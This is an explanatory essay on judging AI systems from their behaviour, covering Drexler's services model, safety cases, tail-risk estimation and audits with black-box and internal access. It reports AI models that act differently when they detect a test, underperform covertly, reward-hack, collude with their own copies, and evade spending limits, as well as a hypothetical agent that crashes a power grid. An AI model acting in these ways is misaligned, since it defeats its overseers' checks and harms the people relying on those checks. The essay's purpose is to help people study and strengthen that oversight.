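Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were acceptable. In the training data, every acceptable string was properly nested and had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while every unacceptable string had neither property. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting the parentheses.

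All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. The researchers then tried strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Some models rejected nearly all of them, as the nesting rule requires, while others accepted nearly all, as the counting rule requires. A third group followed neither rule and accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis.

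| String | Nesting rule | Counting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accept | accept | accept |
|)(() | reject | accept | accept |
| )()( | reject | accept | reject |

The last two strings are enough to tell the three rules apart, so a few well-chosen inputs can reveal more than thousands of familiar ones. But someone has to think of the possible rules first. The third group would have been especially hard to anticipate, because its models could not have been using the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, where it would have got half of the unacceptable ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on.

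The researchers could also often predict a model's rule without using unfamiliar strings. Some attention heads responded to the places where a string broke the nesting rule, and models with such heads usually followed that rule. Yet switching off the heads showed that some of them worked against the rule. An internal pattern can therefore help predict a model's behavior even when it doesn't cause that behavior.

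### Performance and ability

A test score records performance, which is what a system did under particular conditions. Testers have to infer ability, which is what the system could do under a wider range of conditions. A correct answer is usually good evidence of ability, unless the system had seen the answer or found a shortcut. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the system may have misunderstood the instructions, run out of time or lacked a cue, like the people who didn't solve the tumour problem until they were told to use the fortress story.

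Inferring ability from a score also assumes that the system works as well during the test as elsewhere. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude models sometimes represent internally that they are being evaluated, and that removing those representations can bring out hidden malicious behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without saying so.

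Moore's theorem helps explain why this is hard to detect from outside. If a model responds to signs that it is being tested, those signs are part of its input. Real use then lies outside the tested range, even when the questions are identical. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't be sure they've removed every sign.

### What psychologists have learned from behaviour

Despite these limits, psychologists have learned much about the mind from behaviour alone. In the 1850s, James Clerk Maxwell found that people could match almost any colour by mixing three coloured lights. This supported Thomas Young's earlier proposal that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor, which researchers confirmed by direct measurement in the 1960s. The inference assumes that two lights look the same when they affect the receptors in the same way, because later parts of the visual system can't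 recover a difference that the receptors have lost.

Unfamiliar inputs have been just as useful. In 1958 Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, and asked them to complete a sentence about the pair. Most said "wugs". They had never heard the word, so they could not have memorised its plural and must have extended a pattern to it. The experiment does not establish what form their knowledge of that pattern took.

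Errors also give clues about how a system works, but different mechanisms can produce similar errors. Children who say "goed" instead of "went" are probably not copying adults, and many psychologists took such mistakes as evidence that children apply a mental rule. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a simple neural network that made similar mistakes without storing any explicit rule. Critics disputed how closely the network resembled children, but it made the errors weaker evidence for a rule, much as networks without modules made double dissociations weaker evidence for modules.

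Reaction times can reveal the order and duration of mental steps, again given some assumptions. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to remember up to six digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to their response time, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, and that they check the whole list even after finding a match. If they stopped at a match, each extra digit should have added only about half as much time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers.

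However, people could produce the same times by making all the comparisons at once. Suppose the comparisons share a fixed amount of mental capacity. With four digits, each comparison runs at a quarter of full speed, so all four finish after 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds, the same time as four comparisons in a row. Sternberg's conclusion depends on the assumption that a single comparison takes the same time however many digits a person holds in mind. The psychologist James Townsend showed that this kind of mimicry is common, and that telling the two arrangements apart usually takes experiments designed for the purpose.

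These inferences work because psychologists begin with a short list of plausible mechanisms and some idea of how each would affect behaviour. Like a limit on the number of states, these assumptions rule out most of the machines that could have produced the results. Psychologists also usually assume that participants are trying, that they approach each trial in a similar way, and that most people's minds work alike. The general factor is less informative about mechanisms because researchers have not been able to rule out as many of them.

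Some of these assumptions are harder to defend for language models. Two models with similar scores may have been trained very differently, and a model may follow one rule on familiar inputs and another elsewhere. "Wug" now appears in many textbooks, so it would be a poor test of whether a model can handle new words. Reaction times are also less useful, because a standard transformer runs through the same layers for every token, however hard the question.

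On the other hand, researchers can run behavioural experiments on models that they could not run on people. They can restart a model from exactly the same state and give it thousands of versions of a question, without memory of one version affecting its answer to the next. When they control the training data, as Li and colleagues did, they can also be sure which inputs are new to the model.

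## Treating an advanced AI as one agent or as a system of services

Much of the writing about advanced AI relies on the agent model, a black-box description that covers a system's goals and its skill at reaching them, but nothing else about how it works inside. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative model, in which advanced AI is a large collection of services with limited jobs. The two models lead people to expect different dangers and trust different safeguards.

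### What the agent model predicts and assumes

In the usual version, an agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of a = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

U is how much the agent values an outcome, P is its estimate of how likely the action is to produce that outcome, and the sum covers every possible outcome. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising a function like this, whatever its internal design.

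Treating an AI as one agent lets people make predictions about systems that nobody has built. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a program trying to beat a person at Go. It will look for strong moves if it knows only about Go, but it might also call its opponent at night to spoil their sleep if it understands people and telephones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that agents with many different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as protecting themselves, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

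These predictions depend on more than consistent choices. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that a system that never acts, or acts only once, meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions because no two of its choices can conflict. A translation program whose only goal is to translate the current sentence gains nothing by making sure it still runs next year. Bostrom's intermediate goals are useful mainly to agents whose goals extend far into the future.

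The agent model also assumes that a system's parts serve one aim, but a group of rational agents need not behave like a single rational agent. Suppose three components vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits those choices, since U(A) would have to be greater than itself.

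Treating an advanced AI as one agent can still be useful. Drexler compares it to treating the Earth as a single point, which works for calculating planetary orbits but not for studying the Earth as a place to live. He also expects some of Bostrom's intermediate goals to appear without a central agent. For example, services that break down lose customers, and competition rewards better technology, so an economy of AI services would tend to preserve and improve itself. This differs from one system planning to deceive its owners to survive.

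### General intelligence as a set of services

In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, which grows because some services build new ones. Suppose a client needs translations from a language that no existing service covers. A development service would clarify the request, gather text, train a translator, test it and deliver it. The translator would not need the ability to build AI systems or modify itself. Development services could also help build better development services, so AI progress could accelerate without any system rewriting itself.

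Something has to match each task to a service. Drexler suggests representing both as lists of numbers and choosing the service whose list points in the most similar direction:

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

Here q represents the task and k the service. If the first number in each measures how much language is involved and the second how much vision, a request to caption a photograph might be (1, 1). A translator at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.71, while a captioning service at (0.8, 1) has a similarity of 0.99 and receives the request. If no service is similar enough, the request goes to a service that builds new ones. The router in a mixture-of-experts model chooses among parts of a single network in a similar way.

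Several of Drexler's safety conclusions depend on the boundaries in this design. He argues that services have no use for survival or extra resources beyond the current job, which holds only if jobs end. His counterexample is a learning system with free access to the internet and the objective of maximising the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet against a company and then crash a power grid to make the bet pay off.

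Boundaries between services also let developers test a vision service separately and reuse it elsewhere, but the test results are informative only if it behaves similarly when other services call it. Services can check one another's work only if they don't all make the same mistakes or collude to hide them. Drexler thinks collusion becomes harder when there are many participants with different histories and roles, when they keep no memory between decisions, and when one defector can expose the rest.

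His argument that broad knowledge need not bring broad goals depends less on having separate services. A translation system may need some knowledge of chemistry and history to work well, but its task is still to translate text.

Drexler acknowledges that people could combine services into a dangerous agent, and that no sharp line separates a system of services from an agent. He thinks someone will probably build such a dangerous agent unless others prevent it. His central claim is that people can get general abilities without building one.

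### The case for a more unified ability

Critics reply that many tasks do not divide into narrow parts. Someone summarising a long book, for instance, has to keep an overall impression of it in mind while writing each paragraph. Narrow services will fail at a job whose hardest part needs broad understanding, and a service that has this understanding may present the same dangers as the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

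Yudkowsky defines general intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. His main evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. People can learn to build dams, prove theorems and send probes to other planets, although evolution didn't prepare them specifically for any of these tasks. He infers that such tasks require much of the same underlying mental work. In his analogy, an AI that can drive blue cars is a tiny step from driving red ones, however different the two look to someone who doesn't understand driving. If hacking and ordinary programming are that close, separating a hacking service from a programming service offers little protection.

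He doesn't base this case on the general factor in test scores, which describes differences between people. He compares relying on it to trying to learn how birds fly by studying why some pigeons are faster than others.

Yudkowsky's view does not require a single mechanism. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described intelligence as a "supersystem" of many interdependent subsystems, and blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence. The subsystems specialise in internal functions as well as in particular tasks. He compared them to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the whole body and is not an organ for catching prey. Removing the heart stops the whole body, so it is functionally specialised but not a module in the sense used here. A mind made of such parts could have many components and still be hard to divide into services.

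The forum essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* states the disagreement as two hypotheses. If general intelligence is compact, some method that is not a collection of narrow methods works efficiently on most real problems. If it is an ensemble, solving problems efficiently in general requires selecting, creating and combining narrow methods. An ensemble should therefore show little far transfer, while a compact method should show a great deal.

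The essay favours the ensemble hypothesis for human perception. Some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but can still recognise objects, and a much rarer condition has the opposite effect. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But the visual cortex of people born blind can support other tasks, such as reading braille. This evidence all fits Karmiloff-Smith's view that specialisation can develop through learning, so it doesn't settle how general the learner is.

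The essay also concludes that AI would improve much more slowly if intelligence were an ensemble, because developers would have to make progress in each field separately. That conclusion is weaker, because Drexler's services form an ensemble, yet automated development could improve thousands of them at once. How fast AI improves depends on how much effort it takes to make a new specialist, as well as on how far each improvement transfers.

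### What foundation models changed

Many readers took Drexler to be predicting a separate model for each job. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that this picture left out foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. (CAIS stands for Comprehensive AI Services.)

Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer could spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion if each were automated from scratch and only about $1.1 trillion with the general model. Automation could therefore spread suddenly once the general model existed, and only a few companies could afford to build one. Barnett still expected some specialisation, because a smaller model adapted to one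 task is cheaper to run.

The economist Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* helps clarify what Barnett's example counts against. Hanson had argued that innovation rarely comes in big lumps, while Drexler's argument was about whether tasks do. The example has one enormous innovation and a hundred separate tasks, so it weakens Hanson's claim more than Drexler's.

Drexler replied in 2023 that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although he had expected specialised systems and had not anticipated how language models would develop. He now argued that general abilities make specialisation easier, because a prompt or a little extra training can give a general model a focused role. He conceded that language models showed one system could have very broad abilities, which significantly weakened his argument that unified agents would be too complicated to build. He also conceded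 that someone could prompt a language model to play the part of a dangerous agent.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* recommends arranging AI systems as "open agencies" for important work. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from around the start of 2026, describes how such an agency would work. Competing models propose plans, and other models criticise them. People choose a plan, and specialised systems carry out its parts with fixed budgets and limited authority. Other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

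A system of services that waits for people to compare plans may lose to a single agent that doesn't wait. Drexler answers that speed matters most for tactical decisions, while strategic ones leave time for people to weigh advice. His argument is more convincing for designing a spacecraft than for defending a network against an attack that takes minutes.

### One model in many roles

By 2026, Drexler could point to systems in which developers combine models and copy them into thousands of roles. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services. Drexler was right about the division into roles, but copies of one general model, all with the same abilities, may fill most or all of those roles, with one copy planning the work, several doing it and another reviewing it.

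Commenters on Barnett's post disagreed about how many AIs such a system contains. One argued that copies of GPT-4 had the same values and memories and no rival factions, so they were closer to one agent than to Drexler's economy of services. Barnett replied that the copies' values depended partly on their prompts, and that the copies were not coordinating to pursue long-term goals. Both descriptions can be accurate, because copies with identical weights can have different goals.

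Modularity between models is also separate from modularity inside a model. The partly specialised neurons in language models are evidence about modularity inside a single network. Developers create modularity between models when they give services separate weights, instructions, memories or permissions. A network can be a replaceable part of a larger system even if it has no internal modules, or act as a single agent even if its modules are sharply separate.

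Whether two copies count as separate modules depends on what goes wrong. If one copy's computer fails, the others keep working. If the planner loses access to email, the reviewer keeps its own permissions. But if training leaves a flaw in the shared weights, every copy has it. Barnett warned that problems in a foundation model might carry over to all the services built from it. A fine-tuned GPT-4o became hostile after training on insecure code, which shows how widely such a problem could spread.

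### How shared weights defeat checking

Suppose several reviewers look for flaws in a plan, and each misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, three reviewers will all miss a flaw only 0.1% of the time. Copies of one model may instead share a blind spot. If a fraction s of flaws falls in it, and each reviewer independently misses a fraction u of the rest, then

chance that n reviewers all miss a flaw = s + (1 − s)uⁿ

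Suppose every copy of an AI reviewer misses the same 5% of flaws. For each copy to miss 10% overall, it must also miss about 5.3% of the remaining flaws. If those other misses are independent, three copies will all miss a flaw about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as three fully independent reviewers would. Adding a hundred more copies will not bring the figure below 5%.

Copies can also make collusion easier. Critics of Drexler's proposal point out that a model might cooperate with its copies because it predicts that they will reason as it does. Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion. That answers people who think collusion is inevitable, but developers still have to choose an arrangement that works. Using the same model everywhere may be cheaper, but it removes some of the diversity his argument relies on.

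Copies of a model with the same weights can still make different mistakes. Another commenter on Barnett's post reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own rule-breaking output in a new session that didn't include the prompt that had caused it. A reviewer with the same weights can therefore catch mistakes that come from one copy's instructions or conversation, but it is less likely to catch those that come from the weights. The commenter recommended checking with a different developer's model, though developers train on overlapping text, so even that model may miss some of the same mistakes.

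Developers can measure the overlap by planting known flaws. If two reviewers each miss 100 out of 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, they should miss about 10 of the same flaws. If they miss 60 of the same flaws, the second reviewer catches only 40 of the 100 that the first one missed, instead of about 90. Some flaws are hard for any reviewer, so a large overlap doesn't prove that shared weights caused it. Repeating the test with a reviewer from another developer would show how much a different model improves the check.

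## When a black-box treatment is enough for safety analysis

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system usually has many test results but only a partial understanding of how the system works inside. Whether the results are enough depends on what the developer wants to claim. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation make such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

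A safety case has to identify the possible harms, set an acceptable level of risk for each, and give evidence that the actual risk is no higher. A safety case also depends on the model's stated use, because a model that is safe for drafting medical notes that a doctor will read may not be safe for ordering drugs on its own.

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that rely mainly on tests run shortly before release. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of design decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are only part of the evidence. Engineers also keep the safety case up to date until the system is taken out of service.

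Behavioural evidence can carry most of a safety case if five conditions hold:

- The test inputs represent the inputs the system will receive in use.
- Failures show in the outputs, so that testers can recognise them.
- The tolerable failure rate is high enough to measure.
- The system does not act differently when someone is testing it.
- The system stays fixed, or someone retests it after each change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that an AI system's risks shift with further training, added tools and new settings.

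### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a system fails each use with probability p, and the failures are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure in n tests.

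After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of the same ten requests would provide much less evidence.

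A failure rate of 0.1% might be fine for a spam filter, but popular language models answer so many requests that even rare failures will happen. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request harmfully will average one harmful answer a day if it gets a million requests a day.

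Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Critical equipment on airliners often must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this requirement as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they show that testing cannot establish that complex software meets the requirement.

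They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is. After the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, this observer should put the chance that it will survive another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

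Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues. In one command and control system, it took nearly 12 times as much testing to make the average time to the next failure 3.6 times as long. Common faults show up early, while rare ones remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

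Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing. Suppose a company has used the same development method on ten projects and met its reliability target every time. An observer who began with no opinion should give the next project an 11/12 chance of meeting its target, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Adding a good record to clean tests raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements.

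Littlewood and Strigini never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they observed that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Confidence then depends more on whether the simulation is realistic and the program judging the results is correct. People who evaluate AI have a similar problem, since AI reviewers rated the freelance projects far too generously.

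### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

The 3/n bound treats each trial as a pass or a fail, but a test can give more information than that. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this chance for each prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model was to give a particular harmful one.

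They then looked at how the riskiest prompts get worse as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the probability of a bad answer that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they found that roughly

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

where C and β are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000, which would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing a bad answer. A developer could therefore learn from 1,000 prompts that wider use would probably produce bad answers, even if none of those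 prompts had produced one yet.

The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. For requests for dangerous information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the test sets, while real ones can be millions of times as large. The method also assumes users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but someone trying to misuse a model may adapt each request to the model's previous answer.

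Testing a model on each request only once can miss harmful behavior. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the researchers made an altered copy of each model that was more likely to give harmful answers. They sampled from the copy and corrected for the alteration:

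estimated rate = average of [h × P(answer from original) / P(answer from copy)]

Here h is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if not. If the copy gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original would give it 0.01% of the time, each appearance counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Making the copy required changing the model's internal activity, so access to a model's internals can improve a statistical test even if nobody understands the model any better.

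Ordinary rewordings of a request sometimes changed the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording can be a poor guide to another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs across a whole distribution of prompts, using only queries to the model. The paper claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities that could be checked by direct sampling.

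### A classifier with human review

Suppose a hospital uses a program to predict which stroke patients are likely to die within six months, and a doctor reviews each prediction. Behavioural evidence can make up most of the safety case for this program. It takes a fixed list of facts about the patient, returns one number, and has no way to tell a test from real use. The hospital can test it on the records of similar patients, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep using the same version.

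Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can learn about such models from queries. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could request predictions for any patient it invented, but could not see inside the models and was not told which ones were flawed.

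Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on one model, in which the reversed risk factor had only a small effect. When the researchers also let it see the weights of two neural networks, its descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, barely more than the 94.7% without the weights.

Astra also reported many other problems. Of the reports the researchers could check, 60% failed their test. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written to find them caught all 24 flaws. The study is therefore good evidence that queries are enough when auditors know what kinds of flaw to expect, and weaker evidence about flaws nobody has thought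 of.

The doctor makes the tolerable error rate easier to measure. If the program misses one high-risk patient in 100 and the doctor catches nine in ten of those misses, the two together miss one in 1,000, a rate that testers could estimate from several thousand cases. This works only if the doctor forms an independent opinion instead of approving whatever the program suggests.

Internal evidence could still show that a classifier relies on the wrong information. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that changing a language model's internal activity often exposed substantial bias in its predictions where a standard input-output test showed little. The internal method helped identify what to test for. A different input-output test then confirmed the risk, so better queries could have found the bias on their own.

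### A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "inability argument" for an argument that a system cannot cause a certain harm. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot break into a well-defended company network.

A thousand failed attempts in testing are weaker evidence for this claim than a thousand correct predictions are for the hospital's program. The 3/n bound covers only attempts like the ones in the test. A determined user might write better instructions, connect the model to better tools or spend far more money on each attempt. Testers therefore have to try hard to make the model succeed, and the safety case has to explain why others are unlikely to do much better.

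The test also has to measure the right ability. Kearns warns that researchers often treat a benchmark score as the ability itself, even though paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems can shift scores drastically. A low score on a set of security puzzles might reflect an unfamiliar format.

Behavioural evidence can still support the argument that a model is unable to do a task when the model fails by a wide margin. If it cannot complete even easy versions of a necessary step, with good tools and many attempts, small improvements in how people use it are unlikely to change the result. The argument becomes much weaker as the model gets closer to succeeding, because a modest change in tools or instructions could then be enough for it to succeed.

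Testers with access to the weights can train the model on the dangerous task. If it improves quickly from a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If it still fails after substantial training, the case that it lacks the ability is much stronger. This test matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because anyone could then train them the same way. Internal analysis might also detect dangerous knowledge that a model has but does not express. This is useful because methods meant to make models forget such knowledge often seem only to hide it.

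### A claim that a capable agent will not misuse its abilities

A developer may accept that an agent could cause serious harm but argue that it will not. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls this a trustworthiness argument. This argument is the hardest of the three cases to support with behavioural evidence, because all five conditions are in doubt.

Suppose a company has an agent carry out 10,000 tasks a day and will accept at most one serious misuse in ten years. That is one in 36.5 million tasks, so testers would need about 110 million realistic trials without a serious misuse to be confident that the agent meets this limit. Long tasks with real tools are far too expensive to test on that scale.

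Some misuse might also leave no visible sign. An agent that deliberately weakens a security check can produce code that looks fine or like an honest mistake. If the agent can recognise tests, it may behave well in them but not in real use. Its situation also keeps changing as the company gives it new tools, new permissions and a longer memory.

Tests can still refute the claim, since one clear case of deliberate misuse may be enough. They can also show that misuse is not common. But tests that find no misuse cannot establish that it is as rare as the company needs.

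Internal evidence could help most here. Researchers can suppress a model's internal signs that it has recognised a test and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic's researchers did with some Claude models. A reliable method for reading a model's aims could reveal a harmful aim before the model acted on it. Researchers would then have to measure how often the method misses such aims, because the safety case would depend on it.

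### Audits with different levels of access

In early 2024, outside auditors of leading AI systems could usually only send inputs and look at the outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was not enough. They distinguished four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets auditors choose inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the activations of certain neurons or the probabilities of possible words.
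- White-box access gives auditors the whole model, including its weights, and lets them train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and tested the system, such as training data, documents and internal test results.

Auditors with only black-box access can't try every possible input, so their conclusions depend heavily on which ones they choose. They also can't study parts of the system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, they may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

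Developers often object that deeper access could leak their models. To address this, Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves and because it can be used on systems of any design. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough.

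Researchers have measured how much deeper access to a model helps by planting hidden behaviours in models and asking auditors to find them. In 2025, Anthropic ran such an exercise with four teams who did not know what they were looking for. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributes, and the same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* also cites a second exercise, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

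The researchers replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which made larger comparisons possible. They planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of one language model. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers usually gave it one additional tool. It investigated each version 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

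With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many varied inputs. Five tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on two other groups.

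Internal tools did help with some behaviours. One group of models criticised proposals to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which lists the features active inside the model. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the black-box tools.

The agent did not always reach the right answer when it had useful evidence. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a better auditor might get more from the same tools.

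The results also depend on how researchers make the test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily such models stated their planted bias and how often black-box audits found it. A model that hid its aim could be much harder to audit by asking questions. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that current internal tools often add little to a well-designed black-box audit, but weaker evidence that black-box audits would find a dangerous aim that nobody planted.

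### Unproven tools and limits on harm

Internal tools have also done poorly on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had been causing it.

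The researchers then asked another AI to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. It predicted no better with three tools that read the model's internal activity than it did from the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's outputs explicitly described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

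The study provides little evidence about methods that change a model's activity, such as ablation. It excluded them because they would come close to running the experiment that the AI was supposed to predict. Developers can edit a prompt and see what happens, so they don't need internal tools to answer questions about such edits. They need those tools when no such experiment is possible, for example to learn whether a model silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure on the easier questions, which can be checked by experiment, as a bad sign for the harder ones, which can't. Internal methods can also pick out the wrong parts of a model, so a safety case that relies on them needs evidence that they work for that purpose.

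A developer can depend less on both kinds of evidence by limiting what the system can affect. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls this a control argument. The developer accepts that the system could cause harm and argues that other measures will prevent that harm.

Suppose an agent orders laboratory supplies, and losses from its mistakes or misuse must average no more than $2 per order. If one bad order could cost $2 billion, the failure rate must be below one in a billion, and testers would need three billion clean trials to show this. If the bank refuses any order above $2,000, a failure rate of one in 1,000 is acceptable, and 3,000 clean trials are enough. The spending limit makes the tolerable failure rate high enough to measure without anyone learning more about the agent.

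The developer then has to show that the limit works, which should be much easier than showing that the agent is trustworthy. A spending limit can be a short program with an exact specification. Littlewood and Strigini similarly contrast a nuclear plant's protection system, which can in principle be a few lines of code, with the vast systems that control air traffic.

Limits also make a system less useful, and they work only if they cover every route to the harm. An agent that cannot place a large order might split it into many small ones or persuade an employee to place it. People who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. A spending limit also doesn't stop a model from giving a user dangerous instructions, which nobody can take back once the user has read them.
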